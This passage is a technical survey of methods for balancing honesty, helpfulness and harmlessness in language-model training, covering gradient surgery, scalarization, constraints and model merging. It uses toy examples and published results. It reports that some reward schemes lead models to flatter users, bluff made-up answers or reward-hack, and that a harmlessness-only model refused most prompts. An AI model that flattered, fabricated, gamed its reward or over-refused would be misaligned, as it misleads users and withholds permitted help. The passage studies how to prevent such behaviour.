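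These gains probably don't come from the projection. As written, the method builds perpendicular axes from the gradients, splits their weighted sum into components along those axes, and adds the components back together, which returns the same sum. With our two gradients, the axes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the components are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the result is the plain sum, (2, 1). Only a later step, which caps the coordinates, changes the update. Mao and colleagues also smoothed the rewards and corrected biases in the click data, and either change could explain much of the improvement.

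### Improving both objectives at once

MGDA treats the objectives more equally, but it is biased towards the one with the shortest gradient. In our example, it gives honesty a weight of 0.71 because the honesty gradient is shorter. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, point out that a short gradient may belong to an objective that is already close to its best value and needs little help. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length, or its length squared, before finding the shortest mixture. Dividing by length makes our update about (0.15, 0.35), which improves helpfulness by 0.44 and honesty by 0.21, in proportion to the lengths of the original gradients.

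They tested GAPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the table, higher scores are better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
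| GAPO, divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, divided by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness refused to answer most prompts, much as a model with too high a penalty for errors always answers "I don't know". GAPO avoided both extremes. However, the table has no row for a fixed weighted sum, the comparison that matters most here. GAPO also calculates its weights from only the last layer's gradients to save memory, so an update chosen from that layer to improve both objectives may not do so for the whole network.

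Calculating a separate gradient for each objective takes a lot of compute, because each one requires its own backward pass through the model, as *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid this by combining advantages instead of gradients. Their method, PAMA, first replaces negative advantages with zero. It then finds the mixture of the objectives' advantages that is closest to zero. Because none of them is negative, this is always the smallest advantage. PAMA therefore reinforces an answer only if it is better than expected on every objective, and its smallest advantage determines how strongly.

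We can apply this rule to the four answers about the small-town bridge, using the difference from the group's average as the advantage.

| Sampled answer | Honesty advantage | Helpfulness advantage | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1887", stated flatly | −0.5 | +0.325 | 0 |
| "Probably the 1880s, but I'm not sure" | +0.5 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| "I don't know" | +0.5 | −0.475 | 0 |
| A flat year with a made-up anecdote | −0.5 | +0.125 | 0 |

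The rule reinforces only the hedge, and no one had to choose a w. But it can also stop training. Suppose a group contains one flattering, one blunt and one candid review of the short story, with the candid one at (0.5, 0.5). The average is about 0.53 on both objectives. No review beats that on both, so the model learns nothing, even though writing flattering and blunt reviews equally often would raise both averages to 0.55.

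He and Maghsudi tested PAMA on three pairs of goals: positive and long film reviews, funny and long replies, and harmless and long replies. The models ranged from GPT-2 (125 million parameters) to a Llama 2 model (7 billion). PAMA's training curves ended higher than those of a fixed weighted sum in most cases. With GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the sum raised length but barely improved humour. An approximate version of MGDA did worse than the sum in some runs, and with GPT-2 XL its scores for humour and length both fell. PAMA's lead may come partly from removing negative advantages, a step the researchers introduced partly to make training more stable. Length is also fairly easy to combine with another goal, because a long film review can be as positive as a short one.

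### Keeping the stated weights

A developer who has chosen w = 0.8 may not want a method that replaces it at every step. Li, Zhang and colleagues offer a version of GAPO that scales every gradient to the same length and then adds them with the chosen weights. This prevents a long gradient from dominating, much as separate normalisation does for rewards, but it no longer guarantees that both objectives improve. With a weight of 0.2 on honesty, the combined gradient in our example is (0.66, 0.14), and following it makes honesty worse. In the tests, this version did better than an ordinary weighted sum when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse when it was 0.2 or 0.8.

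Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, instead adapt CAGrad to preference pairs. Their method, RACO, starts from the weighted gradient and limits how much each objective can contribute to the correction. Suppose the stated weights are 0.8 for a summary's quality and 0.2 for its brevity, and CAGrad's correction is 30% quality and 70% brevity. RACO caps each share at its stated weight, which leaves 0.3 and 0.2, so brevity falls from 70% to 40% of the correction. RACO then scales the correction back to its original length, which undoes the cap if the whole correction comes from one objective, as in our two-parameter example.

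The main test used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People had judged which summary in each pair was better, and the brevity objective always favoured the shorter one. In 60% of the pairs, people preferred the longer summary. On such a pair, the quality loss is −log σ(m) and the brevity loss is −log σ(−m), where m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the summary people preferred. The gradients of these losses are exactly opposed, so no form of surgery can improve both. The weighted loss is lowest when σ(m) equals the weight on quality, which is again a mixture. Any improvement in both objectives has to come from the other 40% of the pairs, or from what the model learns across pairs.

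When Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with unequal weights, the plain weighted loss generally improved the favoured objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. Across five weightings, RACO also produced the best Pareto front of the three methods tested, on both Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were less clear. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of two rival methods and gave priority to harmlessness. With equal weights in training, RACO won between 47% and 71% of the comparisons, depending on the model and the rival. All the published rates are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, and with so few prompts, a win rate below about 60% is hard to distinguish from a tie.

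RACO's better Pareto fronts are somewhat surprising given the theory behind it. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever their method settles, the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero, so a plain weighted sum can settle at the same points. RACO's advantage must then come from the path it takes during training, which can lead to a different one of these points or get further in a limited number of steps.

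### Conflict in a noisy batch

All these calculations assume that the gradients are known, but training estimates them from small batches of examples, which adds noise. Yu and colleagues consider the noise helpful because it makes two gradients unlikely to be exactly opposed, so PCGrad seldom stalls completely. But the noise also makes the conflict harder to measure and remove.

Suppose the true cosine between the honesty and helpfulness gradients is −0.5, and each estimate contains noise whose squared length is nine times that of the true gradient. In a model with billions of parameters, independent noise in the two estimates is nearly perpendicular. Each estimate is then √10 times as long as the true gradient, but the inner product of the estimates is close to that of the true gradients, so the measured cosine is about −0.05. Cosines as small as those in the SafeGrad experiment could therefore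 be measured even when the conflict is substantial.

Noise also makes the projection less effective. The projection removes the part of the helpfulness gradient that opposes the estimated honesty gradient, but nine tenths of that estimate's squared length is noise. A short calculation shows that about 90% of the true conflict remains. Larger batches would reduce the problem but require more compute.

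### The case for a well-tuned sum

In 2020, Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad improved reinforcement learning results on several simulated robot tasks by more than 30 percentage points. Kurin and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with a more carefully built baseline, normalising the rewards, storing more past experience for the model to learn from and penalising large parameters. With these standard techniques, a plain sum with equal weights matched PCGrad on a set of 10 robot tasks, and no method was significantly better on a set of 50. A run on the larger set took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

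Kurin and colleagues found the same in three image-recognition tests. On one with 40 tasks, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum to go through the data. When they turned off all safeguards against overfitting, the plain sum quickly drove the training loss on every task towards its minimum, so the tasks were hardly competing. They suggest that gradient surgery had helped in earlier studies mainly by preventing overfitting. MGDA, for example, stopped at points where the plain sum could still have made progress.

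Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion from large experiments on language and vision tasks. They found that the special methods did no better than ordinary training on a weighted average of the losses when the weights were tuned. Kurin and colleagues had instead kept the weights equal and tuned the safeguards against overfitting.

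These results are a strong reason to distrust comparisons with an untuned sum. They don't rule out a benefit for honesty and helpfulness, because two scores for the same answer can conflict even in a large network. Kurin and colleagues accept that the plain sum may do worse in some settings, and Hu, Xian and colleagues found such a setting a year later with their undersized network.

The newer tests on language models don't refute the sceptics either. RACO's comes closest, because it compares whole fronts and includes a plain weighted loss at the same five weightings. But RACO has an extra setting, c, for which Chen and colleagues chose different values, from 0.4 to 0.8, for different groups of models. A fair test would require tuning the weighted loss just as thoroughly, including its learning rate and KL penalty, and trying a finer range of weights. In the two-parameter example, changing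 w from 0.5 to 0.65 achieves everything that PCGrad does.

### Tests close to honesty

None of these language-model experiments used a reward for honesty. The closest is a second RACO test, which paired summary quality with faithfulness to the original post. Chen and colleagues describe the conflict as one between summaries that read well but add unstated inferences and summaries that stick to the source but sound less polished. On 2,000 test posts, RACO again produced a better Pareto front than the competing methods with both Qwen and Llama, especially when the weights were very unequal. Faithfulness here means accuracy about a text in the prompt, so a model could do well on it and still bluff about facts the prompt doesn't contain.

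One-sided projection would suit the bridge question in principle. The rater can't check the date, so the part of the helpfulness gradient that opposes honesty mostly reflects the rater's mistake, and removing it does little harm. For the seller who profits from a false belief, helpfulness and honesty really do conflict, and the same projection would favour honesty at every step. In both cases the developer needs a reliable honesty gradient, which is hard to get when lies are rare.

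*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) examines a conflict between accuracy and calibration, which is part of honesty in the broad sense. In overconfident reasoning models, it finds that the gradients for the two have a negative inner product, using a version of the inner product that measures changes in the model's output probabilities. Instead of projecting the gradients, it applies the accuracy reward only to the words in which the model reasons and the calibration reward only to the words in which it states its confidence. Both sets of words still come from the same parameters, so an update for one can affect the other.

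## Do other ways of combining the objectives work better?

A weighted sum lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on the other, so the candid review of the short story, which scores 0.5 on both honesty and helpfulness, doesn't win at any weight. Several other rules limit this. One gives each answer the lower of its two scores, and another multiplies the two scores. A third sets a floor on honesty, say 0.5, gives zero to any answer below it, and scores the rest on helpfulness alone.

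| Rule | Flattering (0.2, 0.9) | Blunt (0.9, 0.2) | Candid (0.5, 0.5) | Candid share, β = 0.1 | Candid share, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 23% | 4% |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.18 | **0.25** | 50% | 94% |
| Worst score | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.50** | 91% | almost 100% |
| Honesty floor of 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | **0.50** | 95% | almost 100% |

The last two columns come from applying the formula for training with a KL penalty to a model that initially gives each review a third of the time. Weakening the penalty makes the candid review rarer under the weighted sum but more common under the other rules.

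### Scoring answers or scoring averages

The same rules can favour a mixture if they apply to a policy's average scores. Suppose the floor requires an average honesty of at least 0.5. A model that flatters with probability p and is blunt otherwise has an average honesty of 0.9 − 0.7p, which meets the floor when p is at most 4/7. At p = 4/7 its average helpfulness is 0.6, which is higher than the candid review's 0.5. The best policy therefore flatters 57% of writers and is blunt with the rest.

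The worst-score and product rules have the same problem when they are applied to average scores. An even mixture averages 0.55 on both objectives, because choosing at random between answers can give averages beyond the front. The mixture therefore gets 0.55 under the worst-score rule and about 0.30 under the product rule, while the candid review gets 0.5 and 0.25. To favour the candid review, training has to apply the rule to each answer's scores and then average the results.

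*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for harmlessness and calls it safety compensation. In its example, a model's answers to two prompts get harm scores of −10 and 5, where any score above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model counts as safe even though one answer is unsafe.

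### Tchebycheff scalarization

Tchebycheff scalarization is a weighted version of the worst-score rule. It measures how far each objective falls short of the best value achievable on that objective alone, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. In the short story example the best value is 0.9 for both objectives, so the rule minimises

the larger of w · (0.9 − honesty) and (1 − w) · (0.9 − helpfulness)

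(The full definition adds a tiny constant to each best value.) If we apply this to single answers at w = 0.5, the candid review has a largest shortfall of 0.20 and the other two have 0.35 each. The candid review wins whenever w is between 4/11 and 7/11, or about 0.36 to 0.64.

Qiu and colleagues, however, define the rule on a policy's average scores. The best policy then flatters with probability 1 − w and is blunt otherwise, so at w = 0.3 it flatters 70% of writers. Flattery declines gradually as w rises, whereas under the weighted sum the best policy jumps from all flattery to all bluntness. But no value of w selects the candid review.

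The rule is also awkward to train on because only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall affects the score, so the gradient changes abruptly when a different objective's shortfall becomes the largest. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the rule as a weighted sum, with extra weights chosen to make the total shortfall as large as possible. Their algorithm alternates between adjusting those weights, improving the policy and estimating the best value for each objective. They prove that it works efficiently for policies that can act randomly, but leave the case of deterministic policies open.

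Another weakness is that extra helpfulness can go unrewarded. At w = 0.5, an answer at (0.5, 0.8) gets the same score as the candid one, because both fall short on honesty by 0.4. Qiu and colleagues also analyse a version that replaces the maximum with a smooth function, so that every objective has some influence.

### Rewards that level off

Another option is to keep adding the rewards but change their shape first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare each answer with a reference answer that is good enough, and use the reward

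log σ(r₁ − reference₁) + log σ(r₂ − reference₂)

r₁ and r₂ are the scores from the two reward models. By the standard formula for reward models, σ(r₁ − reference₁) is the chance that a rater prefers the answer to the reference on the first objective. Assuming that, for a given prompt and answer, the verdict on one objective doesn't depend on the verdict on the other, the chance that the answer beats both references is the product of the two chances. Adding their logarithms gives the log of that product, so the addition acts like a logical "and".

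In the paper's example, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each objective, while another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Each answer's raw scores add up to 4.39, so an ordinary sum treats them as equal. The first answer has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both objectives and the second about 45%, so with β = 1 the transformed reward favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

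The transformation also limits the reward for improving an answer that is already good. If an answer's chance of beating the reference rose from 99% to 99.9%, the answer would become about ten times more likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times more likely under the transformed one. A reward model probably can't reliably distinguish two such answers, so the raw reward can greatly amplify the model's errors.

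Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this on helpfulness and harmlessness with a small PaLM 2 model. They compared it with weighted sums at nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best one, which makes the comparison fairer than many of those for gradient surgery. An answer counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives. The transformed rewards did better at every distance from the starting model. When the model had moved only a little, there was hardly any reward hacking to prevent, so the researchers attribute the gain there mainly to the "and" effect. Further away, training on the ordinary sum led to severe reward hacking, and the transformed rewards' advantage grew.

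This method has no stated weights, but the reference values play a similar role. If a reference is too low, nearly every answer passes and training on that objective stops early. If it is too high, the transformed reward is almost linear and the method becomes an ordinary sum. In the tests with both objectives, the researchers set the references at percentiles of the starting model's own scores on each prompt. They began with the median for both objectives, but raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning because tuning w had shown that the best weighted sum there put slightly more weight on helpfulness.

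### Gated and multiplied rewards

Developers have used such rules in major models. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a gate that selects between two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. An answer's reward is its safety score if the prompt is tagged as possibly dangerous or that score is below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. GDPO's developers also used a gate when they gave the length reward only to correct answers.

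If the gate used honesty instead of safety, the flattering review would pass a threshold of 0.15, because its honesty is 0.2, and would get a reward of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the rewards would be 0.2 for the flattering review, 0.2 for the blunt one and 0.5 for the candid one.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies safety and helpfulness scores. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) score each answer to a safety-related prompt from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and use the product as the reward. A seriously unsafe answer gets zero however helpful it is, while an answer with a minor violation loses only part of the reward.

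For the question about the small-town bridge, the same rule gives the hedge a score of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, "I don't know" 0.1, and both made-up answers zero. The rule doesn't require choosing w. Under GRPO, the advantages are +1.71 for the hedge, −0.30 for "I don't know" and −0.70 for each made-up answer. Training therefore discourages an honest "I don't know" when the model can offer something better. If the model has no useful guess, "I don't know" still scores higher than a made-up answer.

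Improving one score barely raises the product of the two while the other is near zero. OpenAI addresses this by counting indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal or a safe alternative, as helpfulness. An honest assistant could similarly earn more than 0.1 by saying it doesn't know when the bridge opened and suggesting the county archive.

Yuan and colleagues compared this training with the older approach of teaching a model when to refuse, keeping the rest of the training the same. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the older model's. The new model's answer was rated more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. In automatic grading, the new model scored slightly lower on safety for malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although its failures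 were generally less severe.

These results support the training method as a whole more than they support multiplying the two scores. The new method also changed the example answers that the model learned from before reinforcement learning, and Yuan and colleagues don't report a version that adds the same scores instead. Their experiment concerns safety, where the grader has a written policy describing what to look for.

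### A constraint finds its own weight

A developer may find it easier to state a minimum level of honesty than a value of w. Suppose we want the highest average helpfulness for which average honesty is at least b. The standard method gives the constraint a multiplier, λ, and maximises

helpfulness + λ · (honesty − b)

For a given λ, the term λb is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best. Dividing the rest by 1 + λ gives the usual weighted sum, with

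w = λ / (1 + λ)

Training raises λ when average honesty is below b and lowers it, though never below zero, when average honesty is above b. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) writes its training loss in this form, with λ multiplying the cost of harmful answers and the whole expression divided by 1 + λ.

In the short story example with an honesty floor of b = 0.5, the flattering review scores 0.9 − 0.3λ, the blunt one 0.2 + 0.4λ and the candid one 0.5. When λ is below 1, the flattering review scores highest, so honesty falls below the floor and λ rises. When λ is above 1, the blunt review scores highest and λ falls. The multiplier therefore keeps returning to 1, equivalent to w = 0.5, where the flattering and blunt reviews tie at 0.6. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and only those two reviews available, λ can settle at about 0.96, and the model flatters 57% of the time. The constraint allows this mixture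 because its average honesty meets the floor.

A multiplier can still have an advantage over a fixed weight. In the bridge example, the weight needed to favour the hedge rises as the bluffs become more convincing. A fixed w can therefore become too small, while a multiplier would rise as honesty fell below its floor.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Their initial goal was to limit the harmfulness of every answer, but because that is hard to guarantee, they limited average harmfulness instead. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model in three rounds, each with new data, which reduced harmful answers on their test prompts from 53.1% to 2.5%.

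They also compared the first round with runs that used seven fixed weights on the harm cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still preferred the model trained with the multiplier. A fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would give the same best policy, so the advantage must come from the path training took or from gaps between the weights tested.

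### Making the constraint apply to every answer

Peng and colleagues return to the stricter goal. Their method, RePO, charges an answer for being above the harm limit but gives it no credit for being below. For honesty with a floor of 0.5, the reward would be

helpfulness − λ · max(0, 0.5 − honesty)

The flattering review then scores 0.9 − 0.3λ, the blunt one 0.2 and the candid one 0.5, so the candid review scores highest when λ is above 4/3. This is still a weighted sum, but the honesty score stops rising at the floor, so the blunt review's extra honesty can no longer compensate for flattery elsewhere.

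Here the multiplier can never fall, because the average penalty can't be negative, so Peng and colleagues cap the multiplier to keep training stable. The table compares RePO with the averaged constraint on two models. An answer counts as safe if its cost is zero or less.

| Training | Alpaca 7B: average cost | Alpaca 7B: safe answers | Llama 3.2 3B: average cost | Llama 3.2 3B: safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
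| Before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | −12.43 | 91.5% |

After training with Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below the limit, but 23% of its answers were unsafe. RePO also raised the helpfulness score slightly on both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it. The cost model that produced the safety figures also supplied the training signal, so both methods may look safer than they are. On a partly different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 68.6% of the Llama model's answers safe after RePO and 45.9% after Safe RLHF.

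*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other replacements for the averaged constraint. One requires a guarantee that holds with high probability, and another, called RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs. Such a constraint could rule out a model that flatters 57% of writers even if its average honesty is acceptable.

### Setting the floor during training

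*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies averaged constraints directly to pairs of answers, without scoring each answer separately. Its method, MOPO, maximises how often raters would prefer the model's answers on one main objective, while keeping that rate above a floor on each of the others. The solution is the usual formula for training with a KL penalty, where the reward is the main objective plus each of the others multiplied by its own weight, λ. An objective's λ rises when that objective falls below its floor.

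Because the data are limited, a model can appear to meet a floor that it would miss in use. MOPO therefore applies the floor to a pessimistic estimate, which gives more weight to the examples that make the objective look worse while keeping the reweighted data within a set distance of the original.

Agnihotri and colleagues also acknowledge that developers seldom know the right floor. Their method resets the floor at regular intervals to a fixed fraction of what the model achieved earlier in training. This avoids a search over floors but can weaken the protection. If the fraction were 95% and honesty fell to the floor before each reset, honesty would be at about 60% of its original level after ten resets.

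MOPO was tested on several pairs of goals, including human preference for a summary and the summary's faithfulness to the original post. With the small model phi-1.5, MOPO scored 0.47 on preference and 0.45 on faithfulness, while a method based on a weighted sum scored 0.31 and 0.30. PARM, which trains one reward model that users can steer towards different goals, scored 0.47 and 0.49, so MOPO's constraint gave it no clear advantage over PARM. With a larger model and three objectives, MOPO scored higher than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 to 0.31) and humour (0.22 to 0.17) but lower on harmlessness (0.17 to 0.23).

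### Weights that follow the progress of training

A developer can also change the weights during training without setting a floor. Lu, Wang and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in their mathematics experiment, alongside the three fixed weightings of accuracy, brevity and clarity.

Lu, Wang and colleagues' first method only multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front. They tried the method with three reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO. It beat the corresponding fixed weighting on all three objectives in four of nine comparisons, and did worse on at least one objective in the other five. With RLOO and half the weight on accuracy, for example, accuracy rose only from 82.7% to 82.9%, while the average answer grew from 677 to 813 tokens and clarity fell.

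Their second method changes the relative weights. At each step, it calculates each objective's influence, which is the inner product of that objective's gradient with the sum of all the gradients. Objectives with more influence gain weight. The table shows the mean accuracy and length for the versions of the model on each run's Pareto front.

| Algorithm | 50% on accuracy | 33% on accuracy | 25% on accuracy | Changing weights |
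|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6%, 831 tokens | 83.0%, 861 | 83.5%, 842 | 83.6%, 650 |
| REINFORCE | 76.4%, 1,375 | 76.0%, 1,336 | 75.5%, 1,361 | 80.2%, 1,202 |
| RLOO | 81.5%, 1,100 | 82.0%, 847 | 83.0%, 824 | 82.0%, 701 |

Changing the weights during training gave the shortest and clearest answers with every algorithm, though one fixed weighting gave more accurate answers with RLOO. Changing the weights also let the model reach its Pareto front in about six fewer training steps on average, out of roughly 70.

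But the fixed weightings had done better in the first experiment, which used a different learning-rate schedule. There, GRPO with 25% of the weight on accuracy got 83.7% of the problems right with an average of 650 tokens, and scored 0.97 for clarity. The changing weights got 83.6% right, also with an average of 650 tokens, and scored 0.98 for clarity. Adjusting the training settings can therefore help as much as adjusting the weights.

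The second method could also work against honesty. In the mathematics experiment, brevity lost weight and accuracy gained most of it, which suited the task, but honesty could lose weight if helpfulness dominated the gradients. For example, the gradients in the discussion of gradient surgery were (3, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for honesty. Their sum is (2, 1), so helpfulness has an influence of 6 and honesty −1. Starting from equal weights, an update with a step size of 0.1 would lower the weight on honesty to 0.33. PCGrad's update for the same gradients corresponds to an honesty weight of 0.65.

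Lu, Wang and colleagues report limited gains with two other models, Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy consistently fell when their answers got shorter. Changing the weights seems to help most when the objectives can improve together, but the choice of weights also matters least in that case.

### When an honesty score has a veto

Someone still has to choose the threshold for a floor or a gate, and a small change in it can affect the result a lot. In the short story example, the candid review wins at a floor of 0.5. At 0.55, only the blunt review qualifies, and average helpfulness drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

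Errors in the honesty score make the choice harder. Suppose the scorer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an answer gets its helpfulness score if its honesty score meets the floor and zero otherwise.

| Floor | Candid review passes | Candid: average reward | Blunt: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 84% | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.20 |

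A developer who raises the floor to 0.6 as a safety margin would train the model to be blunt. Multiplying the scores is less sensitive to this kind of noise. If the errors average zero and don't depend on helpfulness, the candid review's average reward stays at 0.25.

False alarms become a bigger share of all vetoes as the model improves. *Llama 2* reports that 89% of the answers below its safety threshold were unsafe, and that the threshold caught 55% of the unsafe answers in its test set. If half of that test set was unsafe, the threshold also caught about 7% of the safe answers. If only 2% of the model's answers were unsafe, the same threshold would catch 11 unsafe answers and about 67 safe ones out of every 1,000, so about 86% of its vetoes would be mistakes. Dai and colleagues had a more balanced scorer, but in two of their three rounds it still misjudged whether an answer was safe about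 15% of the time.

Strict rules can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. If all the answers in a GRPO group fall below the floor and get zero, their advantages are zero too. The log-sigmoid reward avoids this by giving slightly less bad answers higher rewards than worse ones. *Llama 2*'s gate avoids it by giving a failed answer its safety score instead of zero.

PAMA, which reinforces only answers that are better than expected on every objective, may have had a similar problem on mathematics. When Lu, Wang and colleagues reimplemented it, its accuracy was only 34% to 38%, compared with at least 75% for all their fixed weightings. The original code wasn't available, so they worked from the published description, and the low accuracy may be due to errors in their version.

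A veto also can't stop a falsehood that the honesty scorer fails to detect. If the scorer can't check the bridge's opening date and gives the bluff full marks, the bluff passes any floor, and the product of its scores is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the hedge.

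## Can honesty be trained separately, or the balance set afterwards?

A developer has to choose a weight, or a floor on honesty, before seeing its effect on the model. One way around this is to train for each goal and set the balance later, sometimes each time someone uses the model. Another is to take honesty out of the combined reward and train it on a separate output or at a separate stage.

### A cheaper run for each weighting

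The most direct way to postpone the choice is to train at many weightings and pick a model at the end. Zhou and colleagues designed a method called MODPO to make each of these runs cheaper. It extends Direct Preference Optimization and needs pairs of answers judged on one objective, plus a reward model for the other. For two answers to the same prompt, training aims for

β · (change in the log-odds of answer 1 over answer 2) = w · (honesty gap) + (1 − w) · (helpfulness gap)

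In the bridge example, the bluff scores 0.3 higher than the hedge on helpfulness and 1 lower on honesty. At w = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.35. With β = 0.1, training should therefore make the hedge about 33 times more likely relative to the bluff, even if the raters who judged helpfulness preferred the bluff.

This is the same optimum that reinforcement learning on the weighted sum would have, so MODPO has the same limitations. Zhou and colleagues report that it matched or beat reinforcement learning using a third of the compute. One of their tests paired human preference with factuality in long answers. Every new value of w still requires training a new model.

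### Averaging two models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, need only one training run per objective. They start several copies of a model from the same point, train each on a different reward, and then average the parameters:

parameters = w · (honesty model) + (1 − w) · (helpfulness model)

Changing w is quick and requires no further training. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless model, so the copies have to stay close together, which fine-tuning from a shared starting point tends to ensure. Rame and colleagues' working hypothesis is that, on each reward, the averaged model scores at least as high as the average of the separate models' scores, taken with the same weights.

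Their closest test to honesty used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that wrote summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factuality. They compared the averaged models with models trained separately on weighted sums of the two rewards by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. The weighted sums did somewhat better on news articles (0.340 against 0.367), and the averaged models did slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). Another test had a model locate small and large objects in pictures. Training for one size hurt performance on the other, and averaging the two models equally only restored the performance from before this training.

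A short calculation suggests why the two fronts look so alike. Suppose that the logarithm of each answer's probability changes linearly with the parameters, apart from the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If both models trained with the same KL penalty, the averaged model satisfies

p ∝ (honesty model's p)^w · (helpfulness model's p)^(1 − w) ∝ q · exp(R / β)

where R is the weighted sum. Averaging the parameters then gives the same policy as training on the weighted sum. Real networks satisfy the assumption only roughly, and only while the parameters stay close.

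Averaging the models also gives a different result from tossing a coin to decide which one answers. In the short story example with β = 0.1, if all three reviews are equally likely at the start, the honesty model and the helpfulness model each give the candid review only 1.8% of the time, so a coin toss between them does too. The averaged model at w = 0.5 gives it 23% of the time, which is better than the coin toss but the same as the weighted sum.

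Later comparisons are mixed. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compared averaged models with models trained directly at the target weight, using helpfulness and harmlessness, and concluded that neither averaging nor choosing the nearest existing model reliably reproduces direct training. Averaging came closest overall among the methods tested, but was far off on helpfulness when that objective had a weight of 0.9. The evidence comes from only one training run per weighting.

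*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) included honesty itself, defined as avoiding made-up answers and misinformation. It compared 12 ways of merging separate helpful, honest and harmless models with three ways of mixing the training data for one model. The paper's own merging method, RESM, beat data mixing by 2% to 5%. RESM also beat earlier merging methods by 1% to 3%, so some of its lead over data mixing probably comes from its refinements to merging.

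In each layer of the network, RESM gives more weight to the model with the larger share of unusually big parameter changes. The balance between honesty and helpfulness therefore depends on how training happened to change the parameters. The designer doesn't state it anywhere, which is awkward for anyone who wants to adjust it.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

A single model can also learn to follow weights that it receives as text. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), each training step works as follows:

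1. The program draws random weights and writes them in front of the prompt, for example 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness.
2. The model writes two answers.
3. Reward models score both answers without seeing the weights.
4. The program adds up the scores with those weights, and the answer with the higher sum becomes the preferred one.
5. Direct Preference Optimization trains the model on the pair.

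Gupta and colleagues report better Pareto fronts than rival methods produce on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. Their method still uses a weighted sum in step 4, so no weights in the prompt would favour the candid review of the short story.

An earlier method, Rewards-in-Context, puts desired scores in the prompt instead of weights. In principle, a user could get the candid review by asking for 0.5 on both objectives. But the method converts the user's weights into scores with a rule based on the weighted sum. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that, with two objectives, any objective weighted above one half gets the highest score in the data as its target. A user who put 0.6 on honesty would therefore be asking for something close to the blunt review.

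ParetoHqD replaces the weighted sum by representing a preference as a direction from the best possible scores towards a compromise. It trains the model to imitate the undominated answers closest to the line in that direction. In the short story example, the best scores are (0.9, 0.9) and the worst are (0.2, 0.2), so an equal preference gives a line through (0.55, 0.55). The candid review at (0.5, 0.5) is on this line and the other two are about 0.5 away, so the model would learn from the candid review. Each preference needs a separate model. Gu and colleagues report that ParetoHqD beat five other methods on two tasks.

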